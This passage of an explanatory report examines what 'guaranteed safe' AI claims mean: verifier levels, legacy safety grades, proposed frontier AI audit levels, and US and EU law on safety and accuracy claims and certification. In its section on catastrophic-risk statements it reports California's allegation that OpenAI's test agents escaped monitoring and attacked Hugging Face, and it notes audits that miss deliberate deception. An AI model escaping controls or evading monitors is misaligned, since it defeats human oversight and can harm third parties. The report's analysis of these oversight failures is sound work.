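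It can also be hard to decide which level a model belongs to. The paper puts hand-made world models, such as epidemic simulators, at level 4 or 5. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physics, which epidemiologists don't have. An audited epidemic simulator fits level 3 much better.

### What each verifier level adds

Suppose a warehouse wants to know how likely its robot is to enter a closed aisle during a shift, according to the world model. The upper verifier levels might give these answers:

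- **Level 5:** "We searched the controller's inputs and internal states for a way into the aisle and found none."
- **Level 6:** "Our estimate is 0.2%. It would become correct if we ran the calculation forever."
- **Level 7:** "Our estimate is 0.2%, and we searched the most suspicious cases first."
- **Level 8:** "Our estimate is 0.2%. After this much computation, it is off by at most 0.1 percentage points, with 99% confidence."
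- **Level 9:** "We have proved that the chance is at most 0.3%."
- **Level 10:** "We have proved that the chance is at most 0.3%, and you can check the proof yourself."

The step from level 7 to level 8 matters most for the warehouse, because level 8 is the first to limit the error in a number obtainable in finite time. The step from 9 to 10 may add little, since Dalrymple and colleagues note that level 9 is enough for a formal proof, where people need to understand only the proof checker.

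A level 6 verifier can even be less useful than a level 5 one. Suppose the controller has a hidden backdoor that opens the aisle when it receives one particular 64-bit code. A level 6 tool that tries a billion codes a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A level 5 tool that examines the controller's internal comparisons might find the code within minutes. Level 6 still ranks higher because its search would eventually cover every case.

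### ARIA's levels 7 to 9

Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. But in the accessible edition of version 1.1 of ARIA's thesis, Dalrymple set levels 7 to 9 for the machine-learning work. The range starts at 7 because he decided to accept some asymptotic estimates as well as sound bounds. He set level 6 for a component for reasoning consistently about the world model, and levels 2 to 4 for the world models themselves.

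These positions are compatible, because the definition of GS AI accepts asymptotic guarantees. It was also reasonable for a research funder to support methods that might later reach level 8. But a system can therefore count as "guaranteed safe" without having what the GS AI paper calls a strong guarantee, which few people who see only the name would expect.

ARIA never found out how well the verifier levels would work as targets for a major project, because it stopped choosing a team for that work in November 2025. Ammann's version 2.0 of the thesis instead describes progress by "scope" and "scale", neither of which measures the strength of a guarantee. Scope is the range of systems that researchers can model and verify. Scale is how close the verified product is to real use, from toy examples to software that survives attacks and later changes.

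### Two systems compared

The table grades two imagined systems.

| | Medical chatbot | Floodgate controller for a dam |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Level 1: a trained simulator of patients | Level 3: a model of the river that hydrologists have audited |
| Specification | Level 4: a limit on the chance of harm, with a neural network to recognise harm | Level 3: the water stays below the top of the dam |
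| Verifier | Level 10: a readable proof that the chance of harm is at most 0.1% | Level 8: an estimated 0.2% chance of failure per year, off by at most 0.1 points with 99% confidence |
| Levels added together | 15 | 14 |

The chatbot has the higher total, but its guarantee is worth less. Suppose the short replies in the simulator's training data all went to people with minor complaints, so the simulator's final step never gives a risk above 0.1% for a reply of under 50 words. If the chatbot never writes more than 49 words, the proof that its simulated risk stays within 0.1% takes two lines. The chatbot could still tell someone to take ten times the safe dose, which needs only a few words.

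A stricter proof wouldn't fix this, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the simulator is wrong. The company would need a better simulator. One advantage of the level 10 proof is that any reader can see that it depends entirely on the length of the replies, which they could have missed in a proof of a million lines.

The grades do help a buyer decide what to ask. The chatbot's 1 is a reason to ask about the simulator. The floodgate controller's level 3 specification covers only "limited" properties, so the buyer should ask which harms it omits. One is flooding a town downstream, which the controller could cause by releasing too much water in order to keep the level below the top of the dam.

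Adding the levels together makes no sense because they are *ordinal*, which means they show order but not distance, like finishing positions in a race. Taking the lowest of the three levels is more sensible, but level 3 on one scale isn't equivalent to level 3 on another. A low level may also be enough for a particular job. For example, a machine that makes only approved DNA sequences needs just a limited, hand-written specification.

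A single system can also have several levels on the same scale. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a system's sensors at level 5 and its interactions with people at a weaker level. There is no agreed rule for combining these levels into one grade.

### What the older grades measure

Engineers have graded safety for decades. IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems, sets target failure rates for four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). A rarely used emergency shutdown system must fail in fewer than one in ten emergencies at SIL 1, and in fewer than one in 10,000 at SIL 4. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below. But it is hard to calculate how often faults in a program's design will cause a failure, so for software the standard recommends development methods for each level.

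DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, mostly grades how rigorously developers build and check the software. Its *design assurance levels* (DALs) run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software that doesn't affect safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. At level C, their tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Under the standard, reaching a level doesn't imply any particular failure rate.

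Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products, has seven *evaluation assurance levels* (EALs), from basic testing at EAL1 to a formally verified design at EAL7. A higher level means evaluators examined the product's security claims more thoroughly, even if the claims are modest. Windows 2000 was certified in 2002 at EAL4 with some additional assurance requirements, but the evaluation used a set of security requirements written for users who weren't hostile.

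Bloomfield and Rushby suggest failure rates of one in a thousand for "weak" assurance, one in a million for "modest", one in a billion for "strong" and one in a trillion for "exceptional". They associate weak and modest assurance with DALs C and D and SILs 1 to 3, but call all these allocations speculative.

They also explain how rigorous work can support a claim about failure rates. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, that evidence alone supports only an even chance that it will last another *n*. If careful examination also makes engineers 95% confident that the system contains no faults, a method called conservative Bayesian inference lets them expect about 10*n* more hours without failure. To cover 100,000 hours of flying in a new aircraft's first year, they would need 10,000 hours of tests. The experience from that year then helps support the claim for the next.

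The 95% has to come from engineers' judgement because a DAL doesn't supply it. Engineers can't yet examine a neural network's design this thoroughly, so a high grade for the development process would be much weaker evidence about an AI system than about conventional aircraft software.

### A certified chip that failed

*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, described a flaw called ROCA in encryption keys generated by chips made by Infineon. Some of the affected products had certificates at EAL5+, where the plus sign means requirements beyond level 5. RSA keys, like Rabin's, depend on two secret primes. Infineon's software considered only numbers of a special form so that it could find primes quickly.

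In a small example, dividing a large prime by 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7) can give 48 different remainders. Infineon's formula used powers of 65,537, which limits the remainders to 12 of those 48. For 2,048-bit keys, the software used the product of the first 126 primes instead of 210, which restricted the choice of primes far more. An attacker could find the primes in such a key with at most about 140 years of work on one processor, which thousands of rented processors can do in weeks. Estonia had to deal with about 750,000 vulnerable identity cards.

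Infineon hadn't published its method, and the researchers found the pattern by studying keys the chips had produced. The certificate may still have been accurate, because EAL5 requires a semi-formal design and testing, not a proof that the keys are hard to break. But a buyer who saw "5+" on a scale of seven could easily have assumed that someone had ruled out such a basic weakness.

One failure doesn't show whether higher levels reduce failures in general. In *sec-certs* (2023), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues used software to match Common Criteria certificates with a public database of vulnerabilities. They found that some certification requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is some evidence that the certification work helps, but it is only a correlation. Researchers may examine popular products more closely, and careful manufacturers may choose more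 demanding evaluations.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the safety record of commercial aircraft justifies the industry's assurance methods. But that record also reflects trained crews and thorough accident investigations, so it can't show how much safer DAL A software is than DAL B software. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that many recent disasters, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, involved unexpected interactions between components that were working as required. High grades for each component wouldn't rule out such a failure.

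### Grading audits of AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) for outside audits of companies that develop advanced AI. The table includes the paper's January 2026 estimates of when each level would be feasible.

| Level | Typical audit | What it can miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; auditors run their own tests on one system | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already |
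| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more; auditors also see internal records, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception; weaknesses common to the whole industry | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
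| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks for hardware tampering | Aims to rule out any significant deception | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

The levels on this scale show what an audit can't detect, which the word "audited" leaves out. For example, METR's review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment would fall short of AAL-1, because METR relied solely on the company's internal version of its risk report and ran no tests of its own. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, such as after a major change to the model.

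An AAL grades the audit, not the company. As Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Advertising a company as "audited to AAL-3" would therefore be misleading without the auditor's conclusion.

The higher levels also require auditors to assess much more than a single model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, a contributor to the AAL proposal, says that evaluation results vary more as the scope widens from one model to many interacting agents, and calls it "a mess". Even with more access and time, auditors may not reach high confidence until the tests improve.

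Companies and regulators show little sign yet of using the levels. Fortune (2026) describes the lowest level as similar to the outside testing that AI companies already arrange. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage introduces his auditing institute and mentions plans for pilot audits. In late September 2026, NPR reported that outside evaluators still had no uniform rules. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California had asked experts to recommend by November whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit.

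Other new schemes don't appear to use grades. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three assessments that the British Standards Institution announced in October 2026. One, for AI risk management, gives companies that pass a certificate, a technical report and a "Mark of Trust". Customers are more likely to see the mark than the report, which may contain important qualifications.

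### How far grades answer the charge

Grades are a good answer to the complaint that "guaranteed safe" covers claims of very different strength. Someone who learns that a chatbot's world model is at level 1 knows to check that model for problems, whatever the product is called. Grades could also make the dispute between Dickson and the advocates more productive, because the two sides could argue about whether anyone can build a level 3 model of medicine instead of whether "guaranteed" means a failure rate of zero.

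Graded levels don't answer the complaint that the words themselves mislead, because the levels are easy to leave out. Even the abstract of the GS AI paper doesn't mention the scales. A number without its scale can mislead too. "Level 3" could mean an audited world model or a demanding audit. In Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which the GS AI paper also uses, it means a model that substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse.

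ARIA's thesis shortens the levels to codes such as W2 and V7, so a company could label its chatbot "guaranteed safe (W1, V10)". Most customers would probably notice the high V10 and miss the low W1, which a specialist would catch. A plain sentence would serve them better, such as "In a simulation that nobody has audited, the chance of harm is at most 0.1%."

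## When is it unlawful to claim that an AI system is safe or accurate?

The company with the unaudited simulator may break the law if it advertises its chatbot as "guaranteed safe". In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

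The company also needs evidence before it makes a factual claim, a duty called *substantiation*. If an advertisement mentions a level of support, as "tests prove" does, the company must have at least that much. Otherwise it needs a reasonable basis for the claim. What counts as reasonable depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and how much evidence experts would expect. A company that claims its chatbot is 98% accurate based on a guess therefore breaks the rule, even if a later test confirms the figure.

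A false claim can also breach a contract. Under the sales code in force in nearly every US state, a factual statement that forms part of the bargain for goods is an *express warranty*, even if the seller never uses the word "guarantee". Opinion and general praise, such as "the most trusted AI in medicine", are probably *puffery*, which doesn't count. But if a seller tells a hospital that its filter "misses at most 1% of dangerous replies" and the filter misses 3%, the hospital could sue. "Guaranteed safe" is harder to classify, because "guaranteed" sounds like a promise but "safe" doesn't specify what the seller promised. Software contracts often exclude earlier sales claims, and courts don't always treat software as goods, so the hospital is better protected if the contract itself includes the 1% figure.

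Securities law prohibits false statements to investors about important facts, and also half-truths. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone isn't a half-truth. Its example of a half-truth was a child who has eaten a whole cake telling his parents he had dessert.

| | Deceptive advertising | Express warranty | Fraud on investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the claim unlawful | It is likely to mislead customers about something important, or the company lacks evidence for it | A factual claim in the bargain is false | An important statement is false or a half-truth |
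| Must the company have known? | No | No | Usually, or it must have been reckless |
| Who can act | The FTC; states have similar laws | The buyer | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors |

Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes the SEC's most recent cases about AI. In one, a supposed trading platform claimed that its AI signals were 98% accurate, but the SEC alleges that it never traded. In another, sellers promised guaranteed profits from trading bots that the SEC alleges didn't exist. Such cases don't show how a court would treat an overstated guarantee about a real system.

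### Five cases about accuracy and safety

| Company and authority | Claim | What the authority found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies, Texas | "Severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 | The figure was "likely inaccurate" | Five-year agreement in September 2024, with no payment |
| Evolv, FTC | Scanners detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | The claims were false or unsupported | Ban on unsupported claims; some schools could cancel contracts |
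| IntelliVision, FTC | Face recognition with "zero gender or racial bias" | No adequate evidence | Final order in January 2025 |
| Workado, FTC | AI-text detector is "98 percent" accurate | 53% in independent tests on general content | Final order in August 2025 |
| Tesla, California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" | The cars couldn't drive themselves | Ruling in December 2025 that the names were misleading |

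The first four companies settled, so no court decided whether their claims were deceptive. Only the Tesla case went through a contested hearing.

Workado's accuracy claim relied on an unstated assumption about which texts its detector would be used on. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed over 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from AI programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that developers had trained or adjusted the underlying model to classify only academic writing. If the detector were right 98% of the time on academic text and 53% of the time on everything else, a customer with one academic document in ten would get about 57.5% accuracy. Workado may now advertise its detector's accuracy only if it has what the FTC calls "competent and reliable evidence".

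IntelliVision's claim of zero bias would have been almost impossible to support. If a company tests 3,000 faces from each of two groups and finds three errors in each, the measured difference is zero, but the true error rate could still be twice as high in one group. More testing narrows the possible difference but can't show that it is exactly zero. IntelliVision also claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces, but Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* puts the actual number of people at about 100,000. The FTC's order requires the company to have "competent and reliable testing" before it makes claims about bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024).

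Evolv sold weapons scanners to schools. The FTC's complaint describes a student stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a scanner had missed, and one missed weapon is enough to refute a claim to detect all of them. Staff could make the scanners more sensitive, but then more harmless objects would set them off. Evolv had claimed that its scanners were good at both detecting weapons and ignoring harmless objects. A buyer who sees only a detection rate can't tell how many false alarms to expect.

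The FTC has since changed some of its positions on AI. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews. Unlike the cases above, which were about companies' claims, that case was about what customers might do with a tool. The FTC approved the final Workado order under its present chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had also supported the Evolv case in a *Concurring Statement* (2024). The FTC's case pages for Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado are labelled "pending", but the IntelliVision and Workado orders are final.

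None of the three FTC settlements included a fine. But a company that later breaks an FTC order can be fined, so a second overstatement may cost it much more than the first.

### What would support "fewer than one in 100,000"?

Pieces sells AI that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false statement that the AI presents as fact. By the 3/n rule, a company needs about 300,000 representative summaries with no severe errors to support this figure with 95% confidence.

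Someone also has to check the summaries against the patients' records. If a clinician takes two minutes per summary, 300,000 summaries take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. If clinicians notice only half of the severe errors, they need to check 600,000 summaries.

Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. At the advertised rate, these would contain at most about 54 severe errors. But the summaries were not necessarily all checked. If the true rate were one in 10,000, there would be 540 severe errors. If hospital staff reported only one in 20 of them, the company would hear of 27 and could calculate a rate of one in 200,000, half the advertised limit.

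Pieces' evidence may have been much better than this. The published accounts of the settlement don't give the number of summaries the company had checked, which a hospital would most need to know. The Texas Attorney General's Office called the figures "likely inaccurate" but didn't publish a rate of its own. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately. The law doesn't specify 95% confidence, so a court might have accepted less evidence than the 3/n rule suggests, or required more because patients could be harmed.

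The settlement's most useful requirement, described in Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, is that Pieces's advertisements clearly disclose how it defines its metrics. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that an outside auditor can substantiate the metrics instead. The definitions matter because a company could lower its "severe" error rate by classing fewer errors as severe, without improving its software. The agreement runs until 2029 unless Texas ends it early.

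### A product name as a safety claim

A product's name can count as a claim about the product, as Tesla's case shows. The California DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it had adopted a judge's conclusion that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for features that assist a driver. The judge wrote that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

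The term "guaranteed safe" has a similar ambiguity when it is defended as a technical term. A researcher knows that a GS AI guarantee holds only relative to a world model, just as a pilot knows that an aircraft's autopilot needs supervision. But most car buyers aren't pilots and may not know that an autopilot needs supervision.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days, and the DMV gave the company 60 days to fix its marketing before any suspension took effect. According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla avoided suspension by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. It had already changed its use of "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise, so the DMV accepted a strong name with a clear qualification beside it.

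### Statements about catastrophic risk

Laws against misleading customers are a poor fit for AI-assisted attacks, because the victims may never have bought or used the AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from these models, or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risks include an AI helping someone make a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from them per violation.

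SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" would therefore not become unlawful just because the misalignment turned out to exist. A statement that staff monitor every test is easier to judge, since records can show whether they did. Because specific claims are easier to judge, cautious lawyers have a reason to prefer "low risk" to a number, although a number would be more useful to readers. The exemption weakens that reason, because it also protects an honest, reasonable numerical estimate that turns out to be wrong.

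Enforcement is at an early stage. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will let the state's attorney general sue large developers over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

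The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. The FTC then demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that it also demanded some marketing materials. Investigators could use these documents to compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives but had taken no formal action against either company by early November.

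California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

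If the case reaches trial, the exact wording of OpenAI's assurances will matter. "Our tests are under constant oversight" would be false if at times nobody was watching, while "We monitor our tests" could be true even if the monitors missed an escape. A court could still find the claim about monitoring misleading if readers would take it to mean that the monitoring worked.

Other states have sued over everyday use. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. PPC Land reports that the complaint cites a study in which about 45% of chatbot answers to questions about world events contained errors or misrepresented the news. The study is good evidence against a claim that ChatGPT reports news reliably, but weak evidence about whether its protections for children work, because it didn't test them.

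### Can a technically true guarantee be deceptive?

Kraft advertised in the 1980s that each slice of its cheese contained five ounces of milk. Making a slice did take five ounces of milk, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. The FTC found that the advertisements misled parents into thinking a slice had as much calcium as the milk, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1992. A guarantee with a hidden assumption can mislead in the same way if customers infer something that the assumption rules out.

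Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice can be misleading "even if the information is factually correct", and traders must be able to produce evidence for their factual claims. The UK has similar consumer protection rules, and since April 2025 its competition authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first.

There are few European rulings on claims about AI. In July 2020, a Munich court held that Tesla misled German consumers by using the name "Autopilot" and a phrase about the cars' "full potential for autonomous driving". The first-instance judgment was open to appeal. Italy's competition authority investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent facts, and closed the case after the company promised better warnings. Neither case involved a mathematical guarantee.

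Whether a claim is lawful also depends on its audience. Suppose a company sells the robot arm with the speed limiter and gives factory engineers the full guarantee, including the assumption that no part of a person moves faster than 1.6 m/s. The engineers can check whether that assumption holds in their workshop. If the company sells the same arm to families as "guaranteed safe around children", the proof is still valid, but a child's hand can easily move faster than that, and parents would expect the guarantee to cover ordinary play. A footnote stating the assumption probably wouldn't help, because a company can't use fine print to contradict its headline claim.

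No court or regulator appears to have ruled on "provably safe" or "guaranteed safe" as a description of AI. The nearest American cases are about claims of scientific proof. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that POM Wonderful had misled people by advertising that research showed its pomegranate products could treat or prevent diseases. The company had studies, but they weren't strong enough to support its claims. By the same reasoning, a company that sells a "provably safe" chatbot would need a proof that the chatbot is safe in the sense customers understand, and a theorem about a simulator or about a classifier's average score wouldn't be enough.

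Researchers have more freedom than advertisers. In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), a drug company sued over a journal article that favoured a competitor's treatment for premature babies. The appeals court held that scientific conclusions on a disputed question aren't grounds for a false-advertising claim if the article describes its data and methods accurately. A journal article titled "Provably Safe Agents" would probably have similar protection if it stated its theorem correctly. A company would have less protection if it used the title to sell an agent that the theorem doesn't cover.

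## What does it mean in law for an AI system to be certified?

A company that can't prove its chatbot is safe may still be able to get a legal certificate for it, which shows only that the chatbot passed an assessment. To judge how much assurance the certificate gives, a buyer has to find out what the assessors examined, which requirements they applied, and whether they worked for the company, as they often do under the EU's AI Act.

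### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess whether someone can repay a loan, or identify people by their faces. AI used as a safety component of a medical device or another regulated product can also be high-risk. The requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, the legal procedure for showing that the system meets these requirements.

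Under *internal control*, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that the development process matches the documents. The alternative is assessment by a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated. A notified body can demand further tests, run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and examine the trained model as a last resort.

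| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, policing and most other uses on the Act's list | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards and chooses internal control |
| AI safety component in a medical device, lift or toy | Whoever the law on that product requires |
| AI safety component in machinery, such as a robot arm | Whoever the machinery rules require |

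VDE, a German engineering association, says internal control is the general rule for seven of the eight areas on the Act's list. For the eighth, biometrics, the choice of procedure depends on standards, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page.

A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities must then assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. Following a standard that covers only accuracy testing for face recognition, for example, gives no presumption that the system meets cybersecurity requirements. The presumption is also weak evidence of how well the system works in conditions the standard's tests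 leave out, such as fog.

The standards organisations missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 for the AI standards. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk requirements through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

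Some systems will stay outside the requirements for longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a hiring system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without new certification, as long as the design doesn't change. Someone who buys such a system in 2029 may therefore get one that nobody has assessed under the Act.

The Omnibus also confirms that putting high-risk AI in a product doesn't automatically require assessment by a notified body. Where product law lets manufacturers assess their own products by following harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they also follow standards or Commission specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. A factory that buys a robot arm with an AI safety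 component will then mainly deal with those rules.

### What the CE mark leaves out

After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. If the procedure required a notified body, that body's identification number appears beside the mark. A hiring system will normally have no number, because only its provider assessed it.

The CE mark doesn't mean that the EU has tested or approved the system. It also doesn't give a failure rate, but providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

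The Act requires the *residual risk*, the risk left after all precautions, to be "acceptable", but it sets no numerical limit. The provider first judges whether the risk is acceptable, and authorities can challenge that judgement. One company might accept a hiring system that wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants while another accepts 5%, and both systems could carry the mark.

The mark applies to systems with an intended purpose, so general-purpose language models don't receive it. A company that builds a hiring system on such a model must assess the hiring system. VDE says a substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. A new version of the underlying language model could count as a substantial modification, even if the hiring system looks the same to its users.

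### Acceptable, reasonable, practicable

Other legal tests of safety also leave room for judgement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires "reasonable assurance" that high-risk medical devices are safe. Its rules define this as valid scientific evidence that the probable health benefits outweigh the probable risks when people use the device as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. A program that misses one tumour in 20 could pass if it helps doctors find many they would otherwise miss. The FDA also approves drugs with serious side effects when their benefits are large enough.

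Most AI medical devices reach the American market by an easier route, in which the FDA clears a device after the manufacturer shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. FDA rules forbid manufacturers from presenting this clearance as official approval.

British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a second distance sensor for the robot arm costs £15,000 and would prevent injuries valued at £10,000. The British test would probably require the sensor, because its cost isn't grossly higher than its benefit, although an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it. An employer who is prosecuted has to prove, in the courtroom sense,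 that it couldn't reasonably have done more.

In its guidance, Britain's safety regulator treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as roughly the most that workers should tolerate, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

Even the bans in the AI Act can permit safeguards that occasionally fail. The Omnibus forbids companies to sell AI systems that foreseeably produce intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the European Union, such safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of producing the images.

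None of these tests requires a mathematical proof. A company could still submit one as evidence, along with evidence that the proof's assumptions hold where people will use the product.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Auditors check whether the organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and corrects problems it finds. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers. It also selects from the standard's 38 controls and must justify leaving any out.

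The certificate covers how a company manages risk, not how a particular model behaves. Suppose a company identifies the risk that its medical chatbot will recommend an overdose, records a manager's decision to accept that risk, and reviews the decision every year. The company could pass the audit even if the chatbot often recommends overdoses. A competitor with a much safer chatbot could fail because it kept no records.

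The certificate still has some value, because a company with no process for handling complaints may never learn about the overdoses. But "our AI is ISO 42001 certified" is inaccurate, because the certificate belongs to the organisation. A certificate typically lasts three years, with yearly checks, and the company may replace its model several times in that period. ISO/IEC 42001 also doesn't give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because it isn't one of the Act's harmonised standards.

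### The audit laws of 2026

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

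The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety framework and disclosure requirements, and how well the developer's internal controls work. Each developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Suppose one developer promises extra safeguards for any model that completes 20% of a set of dangerous biology tasks, and another sets the threshold at 5%. If both have models that complete 15%, only the second developer must add the safeguards, but both can pass their audits.

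The law helps protect the audit's independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must give auditors the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. But it may require them to read this material on site without taking notes or making copies, which could make a complicated safety argument hard to check.

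The lead auditor signs the report to certify "the results of the audit". This is narrower than certifying that the model is safe. The developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary within 30 days, and send the redacted report to the state's attorney general.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for later ones, if a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework. An unfavourable report isn't itself an offence. The penalties make the framework enforceable, but they also give developers a reason to promise less in it.

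California took a voluntary approach with Senate Bill 813, which its governor signed on 9 September 2026 (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating *independent verification organisations*, auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Auditors applying for designation propose their own benchmarks and methods. Developers don't have to hire a designated auditor, and the agency must state on its website that publishing the criteria doesn't mean the state endorses any AI system.

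California greatly reduced the legal value of passing as the bill developed:

- The version of March 2025 gave developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025).
- Another early version, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer of certified AI had taken reasonable care. Injured people could try to rebut it.
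- The enacted law makes an audit that follows the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a claim for harm.

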